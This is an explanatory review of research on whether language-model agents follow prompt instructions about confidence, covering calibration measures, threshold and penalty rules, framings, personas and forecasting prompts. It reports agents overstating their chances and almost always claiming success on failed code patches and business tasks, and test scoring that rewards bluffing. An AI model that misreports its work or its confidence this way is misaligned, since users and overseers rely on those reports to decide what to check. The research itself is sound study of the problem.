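# How reliably language-model agents follow instructions about confidence

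## What counts as an instruction about confidence, and how is compliance measured?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps. It may search the web, edit files or run code, and it reads the results before choosing its next step. People steer agents mainly with plain-language instructions, which don't change the model's internal parameters. The developer of a product writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message, and the user then adds requests.

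An instruction about confidence is natural-language text in a prompt that tells a model how sure to be, how to report how sure it is, or what to do when unsure. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* lists two uses for system prompts: supplying current information and encouraging certain behaviours. Some of those behaviours concern confidence. For example, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the line "If not certain something it recalls is true and on-point, it says so".

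Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a login error, and the agent reports that it is done, with 90% confidence. This figure is its stated confidence, the probability or wording with which a model reports how sure it is. If the programmer can rely on it, she may accept the repair after a quick look. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They asked agents built on the same model to estimate the chance of success at several points. The estimates were 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% for the finished patch, which failed. Over 100 hard software repairs, reviewing agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a model OpenAI has since replaced, estimated an average chance of success of 73%, while 35% of the patches worked.

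Part of the problem is that a coding agent gets clear signals about some mistakes and none about others. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent worked on tasks in business software, where a wrong field name produced an error message but a bad business decision usually produced no signal. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The programmer's easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, and there are several kinds to choose from.

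### Five kinds of instruction

| Kind | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "Avoid overconfidence." | An attitude, with no number and no action |
| Request for a number | "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is right." | The form of the report |
| Threshold rule | "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure." | The action that goes with each level of confidence |
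| Statement of stakes | "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 points." | The costs, from which the model must work out the action |
| Procedure | "List reasons you may be wrong first, then answer." | The steps to take before answering |

Instructions about confidence differ in how easy compliance is to check. Almost any drop in stated confidence satisfies "avoid overconfidence", even if the drop is far too small or too large. A 75% threshold is exact, so a model that puts its chances of being right at 70% should decline and one that puts them at 80% should answer. Scoring that gives one point for a right answer and deducts three for a wrong one implies the same threshold, but the model has to work it out. If the instruction is a procedure, an observer can look for the steps in the transcript, but following them doesn't guarantee that the model's stated confidence will be accurate.

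Procedures suit agents because their tool calls leave a record. For long unattended runs, Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* proposes wording that begins "Before reporting progress, audit each claim against a tool result from this session". This counts as an instruction about confidence, even though it doesn't mention confidence or probability, because it sets out what the agent must do before it reports something as finished.

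Nominally equivalent instructions can have quite different effects. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put short factual questions to twelve checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of four small open models, and worded the same 75% threshold in several ways. The models declined 20% of the questions under the original rule, 24% when the prompt expressed it as points, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. A result for one wording is therefore weak evidence about similar wordings, even of the same kind of instruction.

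### Three things an instruction may change

An instruction may change the confidence the model states, the action it takes, or how well its confidence matches the truth. In language models these often don't change together, though they tend to in a careful person.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on the confidence they state. Models could answer or decline each question, with one point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one that varied from 0.1 to 100 points. Neither their stated confidence nor the share of questions they declined changed much with the penalty. The paper also measures policy consistency, the share of decisions that match the best choice given the model's stated confidence. On a very hard set of exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated 67% confidence on average. At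 those penalties, answering is better than declining only when confidence is above about 91%, yet the model mostly answered, and only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence.

Stated confidence can also rise without becoming more informative. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models, placing remarks such as criticism or approval before the question. Such remarks raised the stated numbers without bringing them closer to the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers. The researchers stress that these internal probabilities are an imperfect yardstick, but the result does show that a prompt alone can change the stated number. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 leading models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that the stated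 probabilities behind their own scores may partly reflect obedience to the prompt or its framing, and only partly the model's uncertainty.

When an agent is unsure, the relevant action is often to run another test, ask the user, hand the task to a person or leave a file alone, rather than to stay silent. A prompt that lowers the agent's stated confidence from 90% to 70% without changing any of these choices has changed only what the agent reports.

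### The measures

An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the size of the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A cruder measure is average confidence minus overall accuracy, which is positive when the agent is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

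Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) defines it as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance.

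The Brier score combines both qualities. For each answer, take the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and average the squared gaps:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better on ConfidenceBench, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. On the benchmark's four-option questions, a model that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would expect to score 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found scores from 0.103 to 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The most accurate model did not have the best score.

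Abstention is declining to answer or act, for example by replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions or tasks on which the model does not abstain. Responsiveness is how much the model's decisions to answer, act or abstain change when the prompt states a different threshold or penalty.

Abstentions can be hard to count because replies are often vague. Under the original threshold rule, Moon found that models openly declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. A grading model judged that another 7.7% of replies amounted to declining, although the first sentence did not say so. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were of this second kind, and a search for phrases such as "I don't know" would have missed them.

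### An agent that succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 60 and reports 90% confidence every time. Its Brier score is the average of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each success and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each failure, which is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If a developer adds "be less confident" to the prompt and the agent then reports 70% every time but succeeds on the same 60 tasks, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25.

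The agent has followed the instruction and its score has improved, but it gives every task the same confidence. Those numbers still don't show which tasks failed or help a person choose the ten riskiest to recheck.

| Reported confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every task | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every task | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
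| 80% on 50 easier tasks (40 succeed), 40% on 50 harder ones (20 succeed) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

A standard breakdown of the Brier score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, explains the pattern. The score equals the variation in the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus resolution, which measures how well the agent's confidence levels separate tasks with different success rates. Here the variation is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting 90% adds a penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and reporting 70% adds only 0.01. An agent that gives the same number for every task has zero resolution, so advice about its general level of confidence can't bring its score below 0.24. The agent in the last row scores 0.20 because its confidence partly tracks which tasks are hard.

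Calibration error does not measure whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that confidence that always equals overall accuracy has zero calibration error, even though it gives every answer the same score. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such an estimator in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using questions with an average success rate of one half. Its calibration error was 0.00 and its AUROC was 0.50.

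Real confidence signals can also have similar calibration error but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for a signal based on agreement in the model's behaviour, a difference within the noise. The behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution. The two calibration errors cover somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough.

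### Three tests of compliance

One test is whether an instruction changes the agent's average confidence. Most people run it informally, by adding the instruction and checking whether the confidence numbers drop or refusals increase. The test is useful because some instructions don't change even the average. But the agent in the example passes it, and so would an agent that subtracted 20 points from every confidence rating.

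One test of compliance is whether a model's decisions change with the stated number. When Moon added a line limiting each reply to an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at the 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by only −0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain, and the threshold made almost no difference. For comparison, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model specifically to follow such numbers. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

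Responsiveness can also be checked on single questions. If a model's beliefs stay fixed, it should never decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Without the added line, one checkpoint in Moon's study made such inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, though the experiment could not rule out that the threshold itself shifted the model's beliefs. Consistency alone doesn't show responsiveness, because a model that declines every question is also consistent. The check applies only to threshold rules and stakes, because advice contains no number to vary.

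Measuring compliance includes checking whether the instruction affects the right cases. The model should lower its confidence mostly on tasks it fails, and abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. A fair comparison for abstention holds coverage, the share of questions answered, fixed. If a model answers 40 questions out of 100, those 40 should include more right answers than 40 chosen using a simpler signal.

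Kaddour and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison for stated confidence with real agents, and one result was close to the 60-of-100 example. They told reviewing agents to hunt for bugs before giving a probability. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.31, but confidence fell by about the same amount on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points), and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Recalibrating the ordinary reviews with a correction fitted to past results did far better on calibration error (0.01 against 0.30). With the other two models, confidence fell more on failing patches than on working ones, as a developer would want. The drops were 16 and 8 points for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

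All three tests need a fixed method of measurement, particularly if the tester reads confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it. The average AUROC of those probabilities rose from 0.57 to 0.76, mostly because the instruction in the prompt was different. So if a tester adds an instruction and the AUROC rises, the instruction may have changed the measurement as well as the model's behaviour.

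The tests also have to be repeated for each model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a threshold prompt that they had used with GPT-4o. Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

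## Does advice to be better calibrated change the confidence a model states?

General advice about confidence changes the number a model states very little. Wording that nearly dictates the number changes it a lot, but usually by moving every estimate in the same direction, which leaves the model no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Most exceptions come from changing the question or asking it several times. These experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, so effect sizes may differ in current models. The bug-hunting prompt that Kaddour and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2-Codex, a newer model, had the same weakness.

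### Cautious and confident framings

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then repeated each question with two cautious and two confident framings. The seven test sets covered arithmetic, counting, dates, sport, general knowledge, law and business ethics. The table shows how each framing changed GPT-3.5's average stated confidence, compared with an unframed prompt, when the model didn't write out its reasoning.

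| Framing | What the prompt adds | Change in average confidence across the seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Avoid wrong answers with high confidence; give low confidence to almost all answers | 15 to 26 points lower |
| Cautious | Avoid wrong answers with high confidence | 0 to 1.6 points lower |
| Confident | Avoid right answers with low confidence | 0.1 to 1.8 points lower |
| Very confident | Avoid right answers with low confidence; give high confidence to almost all answers | From 0.7 points lower to 5.4 points higher |

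The cautious framing, which is close to what developers write in practice, lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence by only about a point on average. Oddly, the confident framing lowered it by about the same amount, so GPT-3.5 may have reacted to the extra sentence and hardly at all to its meaning.

The very cautious framing worked because it contains an instruction about the number itself. A model can "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers" without considering how likely any of them is to be right. If it did so on a test where it got everything right, its calibration would be terrible. The very confident framing contains the opposite instruction and had a much weaker effect, probably because GPT-3.5 was already near the top of the scale. On the counting test, it gave 100% confidence to answers that were right about half the time. Starting near the top can't explain why plain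 caution failed, though, since the model had plenty of room to lower its confidence.

The lower confidence ratings were sometimes more informative as well. On the counting test, under the very cautious framing, GPT-3.5 was right on about 90% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence and about 10% of those it gave with 10% confidence. AUROC rose by 29%. Without the framing, the model gave nearly every answer 100% confidence, so its AUROC was 0.50. An instruction meant only to change average confidence can also improve discrimination if the original ratings cluster at one end of the scale. This evidence comes from one test set and one old model.

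Zhou and colleagues don't recommend any single framing. Their method asks each question five times, with the four framings and without any, and multiplies three quantities:

Final confidence = m × a × 1/(1 + s/m)

Here m is the average of the five stated confidences, s is their standard deviation, and a is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. Suppose a model states 40%, 75%, 80%, 80% and 85%, and four of its five answers agree. Then m is 72%, a is 0.8 and the last factor is about 0.82, which gives a final confidence of 47%. If a model gives the same answer and the same confidence under every framing, its final confidence equals the confidence it stated.

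With the framings, GPT-3.5's average calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.21 when it answered without written reasoning, and GPT-4's average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when it reasoned first. But repetition alone may account for much of the improvement in AUROC. On five of the test sets, asking GPT-3.5 the same unframed question five times and checking for agreement raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73, and the framings raised it only a little further, to 0.75. The framings added more for Llama 3, whose AUROC was 0.57 with a single question, 0.65 with repetition and 0.75 with the framings.

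The method has two drawbacks besides the extra queries. It made GPT-3.5 slightly less accurate (61% against 65%), although choosing the most common answer avoided this. The result also cannot exceed the average stated confidence, because no factor in the formula exceeds 1. That suits an overconfident model, but the method can overcorrect or make calibration worse. On business ethics questions, for example, Llama 3's calibration error rose from 0.15 to 0.27.

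### Personas

Developers often open a system prompt by telling the model that it is an expert, which may unintentionally raise its stated confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. For each group of ten questions, the models estimated how many they could get right. They predicted more right answers when playing an expert in the subject and fewer when playing a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

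Demographic personas also affected stated confidence. Llama 3 and Claude 3 became underconfident in every human role the researchers tried, and more so when playing a woman than when playing a man. GPT-4o's estimates varied less. In all these cases the model's confidence changed for reasons unrelated to the questions, so a persona is a poor tool for calibration even when it moves average confidence in the right direction.

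### Changing the confidence question

Xu and colleagues got better results by changing what they asked. Usually a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in the answer. In their alternative, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, and it gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. They also tried an intermediate version in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The table gives the average calibration error over nine combinations of subject and level. The paper lists Claude's average under GPT-4o and GPT-4o's under Claude, so the averages here are calculated from the paper's individual rows.

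| Model | Rates each answer | Answers ten, then estimates its score | Estimates its score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The intermediate version replaced the percentage with a score out of ten, which helped GPT-4o, hardly helped Llama 3, and made Claude 3 worse. But separating the estimate from the answers then helped all three. The researchers suggest that producing an answer takes up the model's reasoning, so it defaults to a standard confidence level, but they have not tested this explanation.

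For Llama 3 and Claude 3, most of the improvement came from lower average estimates. Their estimates still varied fairly little with difficulty, and they became too low on easy subjects. Both models got about 90% of the college biology questions right, but their calibration error on those questions rose from under 0.05 to 0.17. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely than before, so they better distinguished easier groups of questions from harder ones. On 100 hard factual questions, the usual method gave an average confidence of 87% when 31% of its answers were right, while estimating separately gave 25% when 36% were right. But a user can't tell from a single estimate for ten questions which of the ten to check.

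Another variation is to ask the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this cut calibration error to 0.18 for Llama 3 and 0.16 for Claude 3, but only to 0.22 for GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues made a similar request of Llama 3 after it had reasoned through the question, calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. The two studies used different test sets, and in Zhou and colleagues' test, written reasoning had already removed much of the overconfidence that the request might have corrected.

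Neutral rewording of the prompt seems to matter less than any of this. Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 models. Most of the methods gave similar scores to the same answer when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. But most also had trouble giving different scores to answers with different meanings, which could explain why rewording the prompt had little effect.

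### Debaters told that their chances are even

Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100% and well-calibrated debaters should average 50%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this to test the calibration of ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 60 debates on six policy motions. In each debate, both models gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech.

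Average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing the other side's case. It rose to 83.3% by the end, even though each model had read two opposing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

Some models were stronger than others, so a model could reasonably have expected to win more than half of its debates. To avoid this problem, the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself. They ran 60 of these debates after telling each model that its opponent was equally capable, and another 60 after also telling it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.

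When models were given only the statement about equal ability, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were also given the 50% figure, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Most of this second rise came with the rebuttal, when the average reached 55.8%, and the further rise after the final speech was not statistically significant. No debate with the 50% figure ended with both sides at 75% confidence or higher.

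Stating the even odds in the prompt made a large difference to the models' confidence, 14 points at the start and 18 at the end. The models could have worked out the odds from knowing that the two debaters were identical, but they mostly didn't act on that until the prompt stated the odds explicitly. Even then, some of the overconfidence returned after three speeches.

The models also differed widely, even though their starting average was 50.0%. o3-mini stated 50% in all 12 of its cases. GPT-4o mini averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%, with Gemini's individual figures varying widely. These errors happened to cancel out. A model that always states 50% is no more informative than the agent in the 60-of-100 example that reports 60% on every task. In most real tasks, the developer doesn't know the right number to put in the prompt, though the model's past record can sometimes provide it.

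### Forecasts that events can settle

A model may have seen the answers to quiz questions during training. Forecasting avoids this problem if the events happen after the training data ends, and researchers can then compare the forecasts with the outcomes to see whether a prompt helped.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about the economy, conflict, weather and other topics. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Their training data ended months before the outcomes, which occurred in December 2024. One prompt contained only a request for a probability, and the others added to it or modified it. The table shows some of the results. The distance from 50% is a simple measure of how confident the forecasts were, and a negative change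 in Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 13.4 points | – |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Explanation that the Brier score will measure accuracy | 14.8 points | +0.006 |
| Persona of a well-calibrated top forecaster | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
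| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Write five candidate answers and pick the best | 17.5 points | +0.033 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The warning "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction" is almost pure advice, and it had no measurable effect on accuracy. The margin of error is about ±0.011, so a small benefit is still possible. But the warning also didn't make the forecasts more cautious, which would have been the most basic sign that it was followed.

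There may have been little overconfidence for the warning to remove, since these models mostly stayed fairly close to 50%, whereas GPT-3.5 was certain of nearly everything on the counting test. The persona result is harder to explain this way. The prompt described the model as a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) "known for making well-calibrated predictions", but the forecasts moved nearly four points further from 50% and were no more accurate. The expert persona in Xu and colleagues' experiment also raised the model's stated confidence without improving its accuracy.

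Only two prompts had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and both worsened the models' Brier scores, where lower is better. One told the model to write five candidate answers, assess them and choose the best. The other told it to start with a prior probability and update it after each piece of information, as Bayes's rule prescribes. The harm was substantial. Across all the prompts, the four models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, while answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. An increase of 0.03 would remove most of the models' advantage over that baseline.

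Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. This prompt pushed forecasts further from 50% than any other, but that alone doesn't explain the worse Brier score. Step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as the five-candidate prompt did and, if anything, slightly improved the score.

The most promising prompts directed the model to relevant information. Two of them asked how often similar events happen. Both gave small but statistically significant improvements in a simpler analysis. The effects were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the fact that many forecasts shared the same question or model.

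Longer prompts did no better. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 of them on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One was the "scratchpad" prompt from earlier work by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which has the model list reasons for and against and give an initial probability. In the original version, the model then checks whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough. The adapted version changed the Brier score by +0.003, well within the noise. The check is only one of several steps, so the result doesn't isolate its effect, but there is no sign that it improved the forecasts. None of the 18 prompts significantly improved the score, and one written by experienced human forecasters, based on odds and conditional probabilities, made it worse by 0.023.

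### An automated search for better prompts

Researchers may be bad at guessing which wording a model will respond to. The forecasting platform Metaculus used a program to search for prompts instead, and its engineer Benjamin Wilson described the results in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025). The program started from Metaculus's standard forecasting prompt, generated 25 alternatives and scored them on 112 questions. It then altered and combined the best five to make another 25, and continued until it had tried 100. Metaculus then tested the best few on 230 new questions.

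On the scoring scale, answering 50% to everything earns 0, and matching the forecasts of Metaculus's human community would have earned 38.8. The gains were largest for the weakest model:

- GPT-4.1 nano went from −6.4 with the standard prompt to 11.7 and 0.4 with the two best new prompts.
- GPT-4.1 went from 15.0 to 21.5 and 19.7, with overlapping margins of error.
- DeepSeek-R1 went from 20.3 down to 18.1 and 16.3.

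GPT-4.1 nano could have gained its first six points by answering 50% every time. Reaching 11.7 required informative forecasts, so at least one prompt did more than make the model less confident. But prompts found for one model didn't reliably help others. Those the program found for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with them than with the standard prompt.

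The search's main weakness is that it scored forecasts against the community's current probability instead of the eventual outcome. This saves months of waiting, but it rewards a prompt for making the model agree with the crowd. Metaculus published a follow-up in May 2026 that includes a live test of the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt. Over about 350 questions in an autumn 2025 tournament, the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, below the standard prompt's 4.71, even though it had appeared better in the search.

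Wilson also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names seemed to do worse than the standard prompt, but advised readers to treat this cautiously. The follow-up found the same tendency, again in a small sample. Each observation is weak evidence alone, but both agree with the much clearer result from Schoenegger and colleagues.

### Prompts that match wording to uncertainty

Most users never see a percentage and judge an answer by wording such as "definitely" or "I think". Instructions may work better on such wording than on percentages. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' wording reflects their own uncertainty, using 16 models and ten sets of questions on facts, mathematics, science and other subjects.

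A judging model rated how decisively each claim in a reply was worded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then generated 20 more replies to the same question and measured how consistently they supported the claim. The smaller the gap between decisiveness and consistency, the higher the score, with 1 as the maximum. The final score weights each level of consistency equally, so a model that states everything flatly gets about 0.5.

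That is roughly what happened without any instruction, when the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped, and it didn't matter much which of four wordings the researchers used. Choosing the best wording separately for each model and test set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, personas and promises of reward, sometimes added a little, but none worked in every case.

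Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that gave examples of hedged language and described an assistant highly aware of what it knows and doesn't know. The table shows scores on one set of factual questions. The middle column is for prompts with the examples but without the description.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Hedging examples and self-awareness |
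|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

This is the strongest evidence in favour of instructions about confidence. The improvement over the simple request appeared across models and subjects, and reached an average of 0.24 across all ten test sets. Accuracy hardly changed. Twenty differently worded prompts of the same type gave nearly the same results, which is unusual in this field. Human raters preferred the new replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

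It is less clear that the models got better at hedging shaky claims more than solid ones. Under the scoring formula, a model that hedged every claim to the same moderate degree would be off by 0.25 on average, if consistency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and would score 0.75. No model in the table scores higher. The hedging examples alone also produced between about half and four-fifths of the gain. The models may have learned to hedge in the right places, or they may have moved from stating everything flatly to hedging most things moderately, and either change could raise the score. The correlation between decisiveness and consistency would help show which happened. With the simpler prompts, that correlation was weak for most of the 16 models.

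The score also measures agreement with the model's other replies, not with the truth. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method designed to align confidence with correctness, scored 0.17 to 0.29 in tests on four models, far worse than a simple request. The two goals can conflict. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, stating it firmly is the most faithful wording by this measure.

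## Do models obey a rule such as "answer only if you are 75% sure"?

Models obey such a rule only partly. The strongest models in these experiments mostly declined more questions when the stated threshold rose, but they still answered many that they should have declined under the rule. Smaller models react strongly to being given the option to decline, but hardly at all to the threshold itself. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and nearly all the evidence comes from quiz and exam questions.

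### A scoring rule in the prompt

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages bluffing, because developers choose and tune their models by such scores. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

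Their proposal is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is the better choice when its expected score is above 0. Multiplying that condition by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

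For a 75% threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so it should answer. The table shows the same two cases at other thresholds.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at p = 0.7 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
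|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the proposal, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the right formula but prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67%, so a developer who copied the example would give the model two incompatible rules.

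The same incentive can also be set up as a reward for abstaining. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores t. Answering then scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining under the same condition, p > t. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main test because they find it easier to understand. All their scores below are on the penalty scale, where a model that always abstains gets 0.

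### Four frontier models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without a rule and then with confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. (The article lists GPT-5, but a guide to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2, so they may have used the later model.) With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

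The models did not abstain enough. Each cell in the table shows the model's score with the rule in the prompt, then the score that its answers without any rule would have earned under the same penalty. Moon reprints the first score for the two higher thresholds. The second score at those thresholds is approximate because it is calculated from the published scores at lower penalties.

| Model | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
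|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 / 0.43 | −0.05 / −0.1 | −1.50 / −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 / 0.05 | −0.31 / −0.8 | −1.34 / −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 / 0.02 | −0.17 / −0.9 | −1.19 / −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.07 | −0.20 / −0.5 | −1.01 / −2.3 |

Stating the rule clearly helped. At the 90% threshold, it cut the losses of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by more than half, but Gemini 3 Pro's by much less. Even so, at 75% and 90% all four models would have done better by declining every question. A wrong answer at the 90% threshold loses 9 points, so Claude's average score of −1.01 means it answered at least 11% of all questions wrongly, and Gemini's score means it did so for at least 17%.

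A model that estimated its chances of being right accurately and followed the rule would not score below zero over thousands of questions, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive. So these models either overestimated their chances or didn't apply the threshold to them, but the scores are consistent with either explanation.

The models could have scored higher by checking their own answers. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the final reply was "I don't know". This raised every model's score at every penalty, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 at the 50% threshold, because comparing the answers caught errors that the models had missed when deciding for themselves whether to abstain.

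An extreme instruction, never to abstain, worked much better. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt had no rule and 1.5% when it had this one. The share of right answers rose by only about 6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 56, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. This rule is easy to follow, though, because the model doesn't have to estimate its confidence.

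### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

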